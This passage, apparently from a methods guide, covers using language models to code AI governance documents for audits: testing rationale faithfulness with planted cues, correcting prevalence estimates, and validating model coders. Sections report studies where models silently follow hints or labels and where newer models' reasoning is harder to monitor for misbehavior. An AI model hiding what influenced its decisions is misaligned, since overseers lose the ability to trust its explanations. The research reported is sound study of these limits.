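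Young's figures may also understate faithfulness. Each question had only one run without a hint, so some of the "changed" answers were probably ordinary variation that matched the suggested answer. In those cases, a rationale that did not mention the hint would be correct. This matters most for the hint about an earlier answer, which changed only 11% of answers. In an audit, if two identical runs differ on 5 of 100 codes and adding last year's grade changes 12, the grade accounts for roughly 7 of those 12 changes, but the auditor can't tell which ones.

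### What the final rationale leaves out

An audit record usually contains a short rationale but not the reasoning that preceded it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning, and in another 11.8% it did not acknowledge it at all. An auditor who kept only the final answers would have missed the influence in about two thirds of the cases.

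Experiments on models that grade texts are closer to audits, and they found even less disclosure. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They labelled the texts, for example with a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. When the texts were answers to factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the answer with the newer date, but none of its reasons mentioned the date. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that no model mentioned the labels in its reasons.

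Two models did mention dates when judging factual answers. Gemma 3-27B referred to them in 46% of its reasons, and the labels shifted its choices by 37 points, so it may have disclosed the date every time it affected a choice. A date can also be a sensible reason to prefer a factual answer, as it can be in an audit when a company has replaced an old policy. The cases where a model never mentioned dates are harder to excuse, because a model with a good reason to use the date could have said so. But all six models are old by current standards, and the prompt asked for a concise reason, which left little room for a full account.

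Where a cue appears also affects whether a model discloses its influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information came from the user's message or a tool, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to mention in its reasoning the decision to tailor the answer if the information came from a tool or the model had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference.

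If an AI agent conducting an audit can read the auditor's files, an email in which the auditor calls a company careless could influence the company's grade. The agent's reasoning would be less likely to show this influence than if the auditor had put the remark in the prompt. The simplest protection is to give the agent only the documents and the codebook.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested another protection in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, using models that compared summaries. The model first wrote notes with quotations for each criterion, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer edit. This made both its choices and its explanations markedly less sensitive to misleading labels. An auditor could also hide the company's name while the model collects evidence, since a cue can influence which passages it selects. The note-taking step would still need to include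 a search for contrary passages, because the model cannot later add evidence it missed.

### What a hidden cue cannot show

A hidden-cue test detects only the influences that the auditor thinks to plant. It also works poorly on clear passages, because an explicit promise may get the same code whatever the prompt says about the company. The test set should therefore include plenty of borderline passages, such as vague promises, where the cue may change the code.

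Researchers also disagree about what it proves when a rationale doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a company's D from last year might lead a model to read a clause more critically and notice a real loophole. A rationale that cites only the loophole would be incomplete but true, because the loophole did affect the code, so an omission is not always a fabrication. The omission still matters to the company if its rivals' clauses have similar loopholes that did not get the same scrutiny.

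None of the experiments in this section used AI governance documents. The lesson transcripts are the closest match in task, because the models applied a written scale to long texts, but the transcripts differ greatly from governance documents in subject and language. Multiple-choice questions are a more distant match, because a hint can give away the whole answer. An auditor therefore cannot use the percentages to estimate how often rationales for governance codes are unfaithful. The results do show that an auditor needs to test for faithfulness rather than infer it from a convincing explanation.

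### Whether newer models' reasoning is easier to check

Stronger models may give better reasons, but their visible reasoning could become a poorer guide to how they reached a code. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study from November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined two indirect measures: how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. Models that predict text better in their initial training performed better without visible reasoning, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what their reasoning shows. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

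Deciding whether one sentence contains a binding duty takes few steps, so a strong model may not need to write any of them down. Any reasoning it does write may therefore play little part in the decision. Harder codes that combine several distant provisions may still require written steps, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. It also found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

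More recent evidence is less reassuring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. Mehreen and colleagues checked Astra's codes for university policies but did not test whether its stated reasons had determined those codes. The monitoring results concern misbehavior, so they do not show that those reasons were unfaithful.

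### Whether human coders explain themselves any better

A defender of model coders can reply that people also invent reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. A human coder who knows that a company got a D last year could likewise be influenced by that grade and sincerely cite the text as the reason for the new one.

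Human coders' rationales can't be assumed to be faithful either. Models are easier to test in this respect, because an auditor can run the same model with and without a cue that might bias its coding, while a person remembers the first reading. But human fallibility doesn't make a model's rationale any more accurate. Several human coders may also have different biases that partly cancel out, whereas one model can apply the same hidden bias to every document in an audit.

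Another reply is that a rationale can be useful without being faithful. If it points to a sentence that meets the codebook's definition, the reviewer can confirm the code regardless of how the model reached it. Rationales may also help reviewers choose which codes to check first. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that the language of models' rationales helped predict whether their codes for classroom talk were correct.

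This works best for codes that a single passage can settle, and less well when the code depends on something the passage does not say. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that a substantial proportion of legally sound inferences from contracts rest on assumptions absent from the text. In the example above, a coder might infer that the company won't deploy a model that fails its evaluation, although the clause only requires the company to obtain an evaluation. Asking the model to state such assumptions lets the reviewer accept or reject each one.

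Checking each score against its stated reason may not reveal bias when several scores are defensible. Suppose two companies have equally vague clauses, and the model gives one 50% because it "names a responsible team" and the other 25% because it "sets no deadline." Both statements may be true of both companies. A reviewer who checks each score separately could approve both and miss that the model had favored one company. Swapping the companies' names and coding the clauses again could reveal this, as could reading the two clauses side by side.

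For a contested grade, the auditor therefore needs a reason that a person adopted after applying the codebook to the text. The auditor can defend that reason whether or not it caused the model's original code, and should apply it to every company with a similar clause. If the company fixes the stated fault, the reviewer should reconsider the score, even if the model's code stays the same.

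## How coding errors change an audit's findings, and how to correct for them

A person can settle a contested code by rereading the passage, but can't do this for thousands of codes. An auditor who publishes totals, trends or rankings based on a model's codes therefore needs to know how the remaining errors affect them. A model misses some commitments and records others that aren't there, and these errors often don't cancel out because one kind is much more common than the other.

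### Why the errors do not cancel

In the AI Risk Observatory's validation set, 147 of 474 passages from annual reports (31%) actually reported that the company uses AI. The model's recall for this code was 0.97, so it found about 143 of these passages and missed 4. Its precision was only 0.57, meaning that 57% of the passages it marked were correct, so it must have marked about 250 in total, 107 of them wrongly. An auditor who relied on the model would have reported that 53% of passages describe AI use, instead of 31%.

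The general rule comes from counting the correct marks in two ways. They equal precision times the number of passages marked, and also recall times the number that should have been marked. Dividing by the total number of passages gives

$$\text{true prevalence} = \text{measured prevalence} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For AI use, this is 0.53 × 0.57 / 0.97 = 0.31. The errors cancel only when precision equals recall. A model with precision and recall of 0.60 would get the total right even though 40% of its marks were wrong.

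The next table applies the same arithmetic to the precision and recall that Jaworski and Sutton report for the other codes.

| Code | True share of passages | Share the model marked | Precision ÷ recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 31% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Risk | 21% | 25% | 0.85 |
| Vendor | 7% | 9% | 0.74 |
| General | 34% | 56% | 0.60 |
| None | 35% | 36% | 0.96 |

The model marked every code too often, so the errors don't cancel across codes either.

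Error rates can also grow when an auditor counts documents instead of passages. The Observatory counts a report as mentioning AI risk if at least one passage has that code. In the validation set, the model gave the risk code to about 6% of the passages that did not mention risk. At that rate, and if errors are independent, a report with one AI passage and no mention of risk has a 6% chance of being miscounted. With six such passages, roughly the average for reports that mention AI, the chance is 30%. Misses matter much less, because the model would have to miss every risk passage in a report to get the report wrong. Part of a rising trend in risk mentions could therefore come from companies writing more about AI in general, which gives the model more chances to apply the code wrongly.

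### When the rates carry over to other documents

The formula is circular in the validation set, because people have already counted the right answer. It would be useful for documents that nobody has coded, but only if precision and recall are the same there. Precision usually differs, because it depends on how common the code is. When fewer passages deserve a code, a larger share of the model's marks are false, even if the model is no more likely to mark a passage that doesn't deserve it.

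In the validation set, the model marked 33% of the passages that did not report AI use as if they did. The table shows what would happen if this rate and the recall of 0.97 stayed the same in collections with different true prevalence.

| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Actual precision | Estimate using the old precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.13 | 21% |
| 31% | 53% | 0.57 | 31% |
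| 60% | 71% | 0.82 | 42% |

Reusing the precision measured on the validation set pulls every estimate towards the prevalence in that set. This is especially bad for a trend, because it would make a large rise look like a small one.

An auditor can avoid this problem by using $f$, the share of other passages that the model wrongly marks, instead of precision. With measured prevalence $m$ and recall $r$, turning around the formula from the comparison of two model versions gives

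$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

This gives the right answer in all three rows, but when the code is rare, small changes in the model's error rate can make the result badly wrong. Suppose true prevalence is 5% and the model wrongly marks 30% of the other passages in the new collection, instead of the 33% used in the formula. The formula then gives an estimate below 1%. Small changes like this are likely between collections, because documents differ in how many passages nearly qualify for a code.

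It would be a mistake to correct the Observatory's published figure for 2025, when 45.2% of reports mentioned adopting AI, to 27% by multiplying it by 0.59. The 0.59 describes passages rather than reports, and the validation passages came only from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024.

The validation rates may not describe the classifier that produced the published figures. The mismatch in harm codes between the validation and the full run already suggested this. Under Jaworski and Sutton's rules, a passage can have only one of the codes "adoption," "general" and "none." But the precision and recall figures imply that the model assigned these three codes about 685 times to 474 passages, so the validated version cannot have followed that rule. Jaworski and Sutton say they do not quantify the net direction of error, since their keyword filter misses some relevant passages while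 the classifier wrongly marks others. A new human-coded random sample from the full run would be a much better basis for a correction than any formula applied to the old rates.

### How errors reverse a ranking

Coding errors that affect some companies more than others can change a ranking that could withstand much larger errors affecting every company equally. In this invented example, a model looks for commitments to outside testing in two companies' frameworks, each 200 passages long. Company A describes its commitments in unusual terms, so the model often misses them. Company B writes a lot about tests it hopes to arrange, which the model often mistakes for commitments.

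| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| True commitments | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) |
| Commitments the model found | 28 | 27 |
| Other passages it wrongly marked | 4 | 17 |
| Passages it marked | 32 (16%) | 44 (22%) |

Company A makes more commitments than Company B, but the model's coding shows the reverse. The model coded 91% of the 400 passages correctly and marked 76 as commitments, close to the true total of 70, so an auditor could not tell from either figure that the ranking was reversed.

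The auditor needs to estimate precision and recall separately for each company, which requires enough human codes from each framework. Correcting both companies with the same precision and recall would not change their order, because it multiplies both scores by the same number. Across the two frameworks, precision divided by recall is 0.92, which would lower Company A to about 15% and Company B to about 20%.

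The same problem affects any comparison between groups. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate and found that the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They explain that uncorrected labels give valid results only if the errors are random and average out to zero within every group the analysis compares, which rarely happens.

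How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. In the Observatory's data for 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, its market for smaller companies. The validation included no AIM reports, so the error rate there is unknown. But if the true rates were equal, the model would have had to miss about nine in ten of the AIM reports that mention AI risk, which is hard to believe. Differences between sectors are less certain. Two of 20 data infrastructure reports (10%) mentioned AI risk, compared with 28 of 140 energy reports (20%), so the rates would be equal if the model had missed mentions in two data infrastructure reports.

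### Correcting an average with a random sample

A more reliable approach is to measure the model's error in the collection the auditor is studying. People code a random sample without seeing the model's codes, and the auditor uses the average difference to correct the model's total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general version of this method. For an average, it is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator:

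$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i)}_{\text{model's average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(Y_i - f(X_i)\right)}_{\text{average human-minus-model difference}}$$

Here $f$ is the model's code, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $Y$ is the human code. The model alone codes $N$ passages, and both the model and people code another $n$.

Suppose a model marks 40% of 1,000 random passages from a large collection. In another 100 random passages, it marks 42 and people mark 31. The model's rate is 11 percentage points higher than theirs, so the corrected estimate is 40 − 11 = 29%. This correction doesn't require the model to be accurate or its errors to be random, because if the model marks too many passages, the sample will on average show by how much.

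The correction has its own uncertainty, because another 100 passages would have given a different figure. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the differences and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of the model's codes. If the model made 13 false positives and 2 misses in the sample, the first variance is about 0.138 and the second is 0.24. The standard error is then 0.040, which gives a 95% interval of about 21% to 37%.

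An auditor who used only the 100 human codes would report 31% with a standard error of 0.046. Coding 1,000 more passages with the model therefore improved precision only as much as hand-coding about 32 more would have. Coding still more with the model would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample.

If the 1,000 passages are the whole collection and include the 100, the standard errors fall to about 0.035 with the model and 0.044 without it. This applies to many governance audits, because they code every available document. Both calculations assume that the sampled passages are independent. If the auditor draws the 100 passages from only five frameworks, the true uncertainty is probably larger, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes within a document.

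### When the correction makes things worse

Adding the model's codes can even make the estimate less precise, which happens easily with rare codes. Suppose people mark 5 of the 100 sampled passages, and the model finds 4 of these but also wrongly marks 6 others. Its recall is 80%, but the differences between its codes and the human codes vary more than the human codes do.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the model's codes a weight, $\lambda$:

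$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

$\bar{Y}_n$ is the average human code in the sample, $\bar{f}_n$ is the model's average in the same sample, and $\bar{f}_N$ is its average in the larger set. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The method sets the weight to make the estimate as precise as possible, based on how closely the model's codes follow the human ones. The table compares standard errors for the two examples. For the second example, it assumes that the model marks 10% of the larger set.

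| Method | Code in 31% of passages | Code in 5% of passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 0.046 | 0.022 |
| Plain correction | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Weighted correction | 0.034 | 0.019 |

In the first example, the best weight is about 0.6, and the estimate becomes 29.8%. The model's codes are now worth about 80 additional human codes instead of 32. An auditor who already has the human sample should therefore prefer the weighted version. Weighting still doesn't help much with rare codes. With only five true cases in the sample, one more or one fewer would change the result noticeably, and the theory behind these standard errors assumes larger samples.

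### Sampling some documents more heavily

An auditor may want people to code more of some documents than others, for example because a rare code appears mostly in long laws. Egami and colleagues developed a method for this called design-based supervised learning. It first trains a statistical model to predict the human code from the language model's code and other information about the document. It then calculates a corrected value for each document:

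$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - g_i\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the predicted code, $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded the document and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the document was selected for human coding. Dividing by this probability makes up for the uneven sampling. A document with a 10% chance of selection stands in for ten documents, so its correction counts ten times. The auditor can then use the corrected values in a regression, for instance to test whether binding duties are more common in state laws than in federal ones.

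The method requires every document to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A sample of documents chosen because they seemed interesting doesn't qualify. The Observatory's validation set covered only large companies, so it wouldn't qualify for correcting the figures for all listed companies. Egami and colleagues also note that their condition excludes documents of interest that are not available when people do the coding. An auditor therefore can't use this year's sample to correct next year's frameworks with the same guarantee.

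### How corrections fared in tests

Baumann and colleagues measured how often model-coded data lead to wrong conclusions and tested 21 ways of using human codes to prevent this. These ways combined different methods of choosing texts for people to code, using the human codes and selecting the language model. The number of human codes ranged from 25 to 1,000.

The simplest correction, replacing the model's codes with human ones wherever these existed, helped little. When two groups of texts did not really differ, analyses using this correction or the model's codes alone still showed a difference 30% to 38% of the time. Using 100 human codes and no model codes cut this to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, in which people code more of the texts where the model is expected to be wrong, lowered the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human codes. Design-based supervised learning also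 reduced false positives substantially.

However, the corrected analyses missed real differences more often than analyses that combined human and model codes without correction, by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues describe this as an unavoidable statistical trade-off rather than a failure of the methods. The uncorrected analyses find more real differences partly because they treat thousands of uncertain codes as certain, which also makes them find differences that don't exist.

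A small human-coded sample doesn't contain enough information to detect most differences. Suppose 30% of company frameworks and 45% of laws contain a certain commitment, and people code 50 of each. A standard test at the 5% level would miss this difference about two thirds of the time. A correction can improve on this only to the extent that the model's codes are accurate.

With 1,000 human codes, using them alone worked best on average and reduced the overall rate of wrong conclusions to about 20%, compared with 31% to 50% for uncorrected model codes. The choice of which texts people coded made little difference. Choosing the language model that performed best on the human sample lowered the error rate by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

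Human codes alone did better than human codes combined with corrected model codes, which is surprising because a well-weighted correction should in theory do no worse. One likely reason is that the theory holds for large samples, while these methods had to estimate the model's errors from a small one. The models were also weaker than today's, so they left more errors to correct. In the example with 100 human codes, if the model had made 3 false positives instead of 13, with the same 2 misses, even the plain correction would have been as precise as about 300 human codes. Corrections may therefore be more useful now than they were in these tests, at least for codes that current models apply accurately.

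Baumann and colleagues recommend human codes alone, or confidence-driven inference, when a false positive would be worse than a missed difference, and the uncorrected combination when the reverse is true. The second recommendation is hard to accept for a published audit. If an auditor reports that one country's laws protect people less than another's, readers will assume that the chance of a false alarm is about 5%, not 30% or more. An auditor who must avoid missing a real difference should have people code more documents, or report the uncorrected result only as a lead for further study.

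### Passages with no single right code

All these corrections treat the human codes as correct. If people overlook one commitment in ten, the corrected total will be too low. More human coders can reduce such oversights, but they can't settle whether a sentence like "We expect to involve external experts in testing where appropriate" is a commitment to outside testing, because careful coders could reasonably disagree. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so their tests provide little information about such cases.

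Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. The auditor identifies the ambiguous texts, then calculates the result once with all of them coded "no" and once with all of them coded "yes":

$$\frac{C}{N} \;\leq\; \theta \;\leq\; \frac{C + A}{N}$$

The share of texts to which the code applies, $\theta$, lies between $C/N$ and $(C+A)/N$, where $N$ is the number of texts, $C$ is the number of clear texts coded "yes," and $A$ is the number of ambiguous texts. If 12 of 100 texts are ambiguous and 25 of the other 88 contain a commitment, the range is 25% to 37%. The width of the range is always the share of ambiguous texts, so narrowing it requires a clearer codebook rather than more documents.

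The simple formula assumes that the codes for clear texts are correct, although a fuller version in the paper's appendix corrects those too. The simple formula also requires someone to decide which texts are ambiguous. Overlooking ambiguous texts can make the range too narrow, while including clear ones only makes it wider than necessary, so Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a coder can't rule out a defensible alternative code.

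For a large collection, people can judge ambiguity in a random sample of passages, and disagreement between several models can serve as a rough indicator for the rest. The difference estimator then uses the sample to correct that indicator. If the models disagree on 8% of all passages, and in the sample they disagree on 9% while people find 12% ambiguous, the corrected share of ambiguous passages is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%.

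Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat in UN speeches. Seven open-weight models coded 4,525 speech segments, and the three authors reviewed a random sample of 200 and judged 24 of them ambiguous. Both the uncorrected regression and design-based supervised learning gave much more precise results than the bounds, but that precision depended on treating every segment as having one right code. Other defensible codes for the ambiguous segments could reverse the sign of an estimated effect, making a group of countries that seemed more likely to use security language seem less likely to.

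The bounds can overstate the uncertainty in a ranking. Suppose one company's range is 25% to 37% and another's is 20% to 30%. The ranges overlap, so the second company could come out ahead, but only if the auditor coded most of the first company's vague passages "no" and most of the second's "yes." If both companies use the same vague phrases, no consistent rule would produce that result. A strict rule would give 25% and 20%, and a lenient one 37% and 30%, so the first company leads either way. The overlap matters only when the companies' passages are vague in different ways, because a reasonable rule could then favor one of them.

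### Why a corrected average does not repair one company's grade

A correction estimates how many codes are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones. In the example with a corrected estimate of 29%, 13 of the 42 passages that the model marked in the sample were false positives. At that rate, about 124 of the 400 passages it marked in the larger set are probably false positives. A company that the model credited with a commitment can't tell from the correction whether its own code is wrong.

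Subtracting the average error from every company's score does not correct errors that differ between companies. Suppose a model scores two of four companies correctly and gives the other two 12 points too many. The average error is 6 points, so subtracting it would leave the first two scores 6 points too low and the other two 6 points too high.

| Company | Correct score | Model's score | Score after subtracting 6 |
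|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 | 46 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| C | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 64 |
| Average | 55 | 61 | 55 |

The average is now right, but all four scores are wrong, where before only two were. The order is still wrong, with A ahead of B and C ahead of D. Companies B and D could reasonably complain that they lost points for errors in other companies' grades.

Design-based supervised learning has the same limit. Egami and colleagues designed it to explain patterns in a collection, which they distinguish from classifying individual texts. Its corrected values make no sense as codes for individual documents, so an audit could not publish them as grades. If the predicted code for a document is 1, a person codes it 0 and the document had a 10% chance of being selected for human coding, the formula gives 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. This value works in an average because the document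 stands in for nine others that nobody read.

An auditor could correct each company's total separately by having people code a random sample of passages from its framework, but this takes almost as much work as coding the whole framework. With the error rates in the example, the auditor would need about 210 passages to estimate one company's share to within 5 percentage points. If the framework has only 60 passages, people would have to code about 47 of them.

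## How to validate a model coder before an audit relies on it

Because a single company's grade is hard to correct afterwards, an auditor needs to know in advance whether the model is accurate enough. In published research, validation is often poor. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used language models for 50 measurement tasks. For eight of the tasks, the papers reported no validation. For some others, they compared the model with people on a tiny sample, such as 50 out of 68,000 posts. If a code applied to 5% of those posts, the sample would have contained two or three examples of it.

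A sound validation has seven steps, listed below in order. Many come from content analysis. For example, Hayes and Krippendorff's conditions for human coders include shared instructions, independent work and a random sample. *Reliability in Content Analysis*, a page from Kimberly Neuendorf's guide to the method, calls agreement between coders the field's main reliability concern.

| Step | Reason | Origin |
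|---|---|---|
| Pilot the codebook with people | A model can't reliably apply rules that people read differently | Content analysis |
| Freeze the codebook, prompt, model and software | The coder in the audit must be the one that passed the test | Content analysis for the codebook, new for the rest |
| Set the pass mark | An auditor who has seen the results may pick a mark that the model meets | Content analysis has customary cut-offs, but tests against a human baseline are new |
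| Draw a fresh validation sample | A model looks better on texts that helped to shape its prompt | Content analysis for random sampling, machine learning for separate test texts |
| Have at least two people code it without seeing the model's codes | One person's codes give no measure of human error, and people may copy a model | Content analysis for independence, new for hiding the model's codes |
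| Report results for each code | A good average can hide a code that fails | Content analysis |
| Check again during use | The documents or the model may change | Content analysis for human drift, new for model versions |

### Piloting and freezing

In the pilot, people independently code a small set of texts, compare their codes and rewrite the rules that caused disagreement. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (*Executable Governance for AI*, 2025) used 30 items for this when they built reference labels for rules extracted from documents such as the EU's AI Act. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026), three coders worked through 289 teachers' messages in three rounds, and their agreement improved. Some of that improvement may come from coders learning each other's habits, which doesn't help a model, so any rule coders settle in discussion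 has to go into the codebook.

Trained coders can still disagree, so their agreement needs to be measured. In Liu's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, two trained people scored 200 short speeches from the UK House of Commons. On the scale for how well speakers engaged with opposing arguments, one coder gave the top score to 47.5% of the speeches and the other to 1%. The first accepted any substantive engagement with an opposing view, while the second required an explicit rebuttal. Both readings fitted the codebook, so no choice of model could have solved the problem.

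Once human coders can agree, the auditor tunes the prompt on the pilot texts. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers revised the prompt until the model's kappa with human codes exceeded 0.61. They kept the texts used for tuning out of the formal comparison, because repeated revision can fit a prompt to the quirks of a few texts.

The auditor then freezes everything that can affect a code, including the filter that selects passages and the program that reads the model's answers. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) warns that agreement achieved in a carefully engineered workflow may not carry over to a less controlled one. If an auditor tests a model on clean, hand-picked passages and then runs it on badly converted PDFs, the test doesn't show how reliably the model codes those PDFs.

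### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should depend on how the audit will use the codes. A coverage map that will report gaps needs high recall, while a compliance check needs high precision. An auditor might require the lower end of the 95% interval for recall to be at least 0.80.

The agreement measure also needs to be chosen in advance. Liu had registered Cohen's kappa as the main measure but switched to Gwet's AC1 because most speeches had received the same score. Liu had listed AC1 as a safeguard in the registered plan, disclosed the switch in the thesis, and reported both measures. But the two human coders' agreement was 0.05 to 0.25 by kappa and 0.48 to 0.94 by AC1, so the switch made very poor agreement look good on two of the three scales.

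If a model fails, the auditor can improve the prompt and test the model again, but only on a fresh sample, because the old one has influenced the prompt. Each retry also adds a chance to pass by luck, so the auditor should report the number of attempts.

### How many passages people need to code

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) shows what to avoid when validating a model coder. The researchers tested a model on the same 400 posts and comments they had used to develop the codebook, and the human coders could see the model's labels. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't estimate the error rate in the full collection. By contrast, in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a study of chatbots' mental health advice, the researchers held back 200 responses as a test set. They finished changing the coding instructions before using the test set, and checked the model's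 codes against it only once.

Rare codes determine how large the sample must be. If a code applies to 5% of passages, a random sample of 500 will contain about 25 true cases, and recall can be estimated only from those 25. If the model finds 23 of them, its estimated recall is 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.98, so it could be missing anywhere from 2% to 25% of true cases.

| True cases in the sample | Cases the model found | 95% interval for recall | Passages to read if prevalence is 5% | Passages to read if prevalence is 1% |
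|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 0.75–0.98 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 46 | 0.81–0.97 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 92 | 0.85–0.96 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 184 | 0.87–0.95 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

If the lower end of the interval must be at least 0.80, the model in the top row fails and the model in the second row passes, although both have a recall of 0.92. The failure means only that 25 cases are too few to show that the model is good enough.

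Few auditors have time to read 2,500 passages to find 25 cases, so a common approach is stratified sampling, which divides the collection into groups and samples some more heavily than others. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) validated a model's labels on 250 news articles. The sample consisted of 100 articles the model had labeled "dovish," 75 "hawkish" and 75 "not relevant," because a random sample would have contained too few articles in the last two groups.

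Results from such a sample need reweighting, as in design-based supervised learning. In this invented example, a model has coded 10,000 passages for commitments to outside testing.

| | Passages the model marked | Passages it did not mark |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 500 | 9,500 |
| Coded by people | 200 | 300 |
| True commitments people found | 160 | 3 |
| Passages that each coded passage represents | 2.5 | 31.7 |
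| Estimated commitments in the collection | 400 | 95 |

In the sample, the model found 160 of 163 commitments, an apparent recall of 98%. Reweighting lowers the estimate to about 400 of 495, or 81%.

Even the corrected figure is very uncertain, because the estimate of 95 missed commitments depends on three passages. The interval for that estimate runs from about 20 to 275, so recall could be anywhere from 59% to 95%. The precision estimate is much less uncertain, at 80% with an interval of 74% to 85%. Sampling by the model's own codes is therefore mainly useful for estimating precision.

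To check recall, the auditor can group the unmarked passages that nearly qualified, such as those a second model marked, and sample that group heavily. The remaining passages still need checking. If people read 300 of the remaining 8,500 and find no commitments, about 85 of the 8,500 (1%) could still contain one.

### Coding the sample and reporting the results

The people who code the sample should work from the frozen codebook, and ideally none of them should have written it. They should settle their disagreements before they see the model's codes. The auditor should keep each coder's original codes, because these are the only record of how often the coders disagreed.

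Codes that are supposed to be human may now come from a language model. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models for their tasks. If a coder pastes passages into the chatbot under test, the validation compares the model with itself. *Jawboning the Fed* tried to discourage this by telling its three coders that their own judgment was valued even if it slowed the work. An auditor with a small sample could go further and supervise the coding.

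A model's agreement with human coders can vary widely between codes in the same codebook. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users push back, kappa between people and models ranged from 0.87 for one code to 0.21 for another. An auditor who knows the agreement for each code can use the model where agreement is high and give the other codes to people. Agreement among human coders also varies. Datla and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule, but an alpha of only 0.63 on whom the rule applied to.

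If the audit combines codes into a grade, the grade needs its own validation. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains that most of the decisions behind a label can be correct but combined incorrectly.

### Testing a model against human agreement

A model's score means little unless auditors also know how well people do on the same code. If auditors test whether the model differs significantly from people, a small sample will rarely show a significant difference, so the model is more likely to pass when they collect less data.

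Equivalence and non-inferiority tests avoid the problem by requiring the auditor to state a margin, the largest acceptable difference between the model and human coders. In a non-inferiority test, the auditor must show that the model is not worse than human coders by more than the margin. An equivalence test also requires showing that the model is not better by more than the margin. A small sample makes the model more likely to fail either test, because the confidence interval will be wide and will probably extend beyond the margin.

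Four language models scored the 200 parliamentary speeches, and Liu took the median of their scores. Liu used an equivalence test to compare the median's agreement with the lead coder to the agreement between the two human coders. The models passed if the whole 95% interval for the difference lay within the test's margin, −0.10 to 0.10. Agreement in the table is AC1.

| Scale | Two people | Models and lead coder | Difference, with 95% interval | Models and other coder |
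|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.04 (−0.070 to −0.005) | 0.87 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.05 (−0.080 to −0.025) | 0.93 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 (−0.064 to 0.058) | 0.76 |

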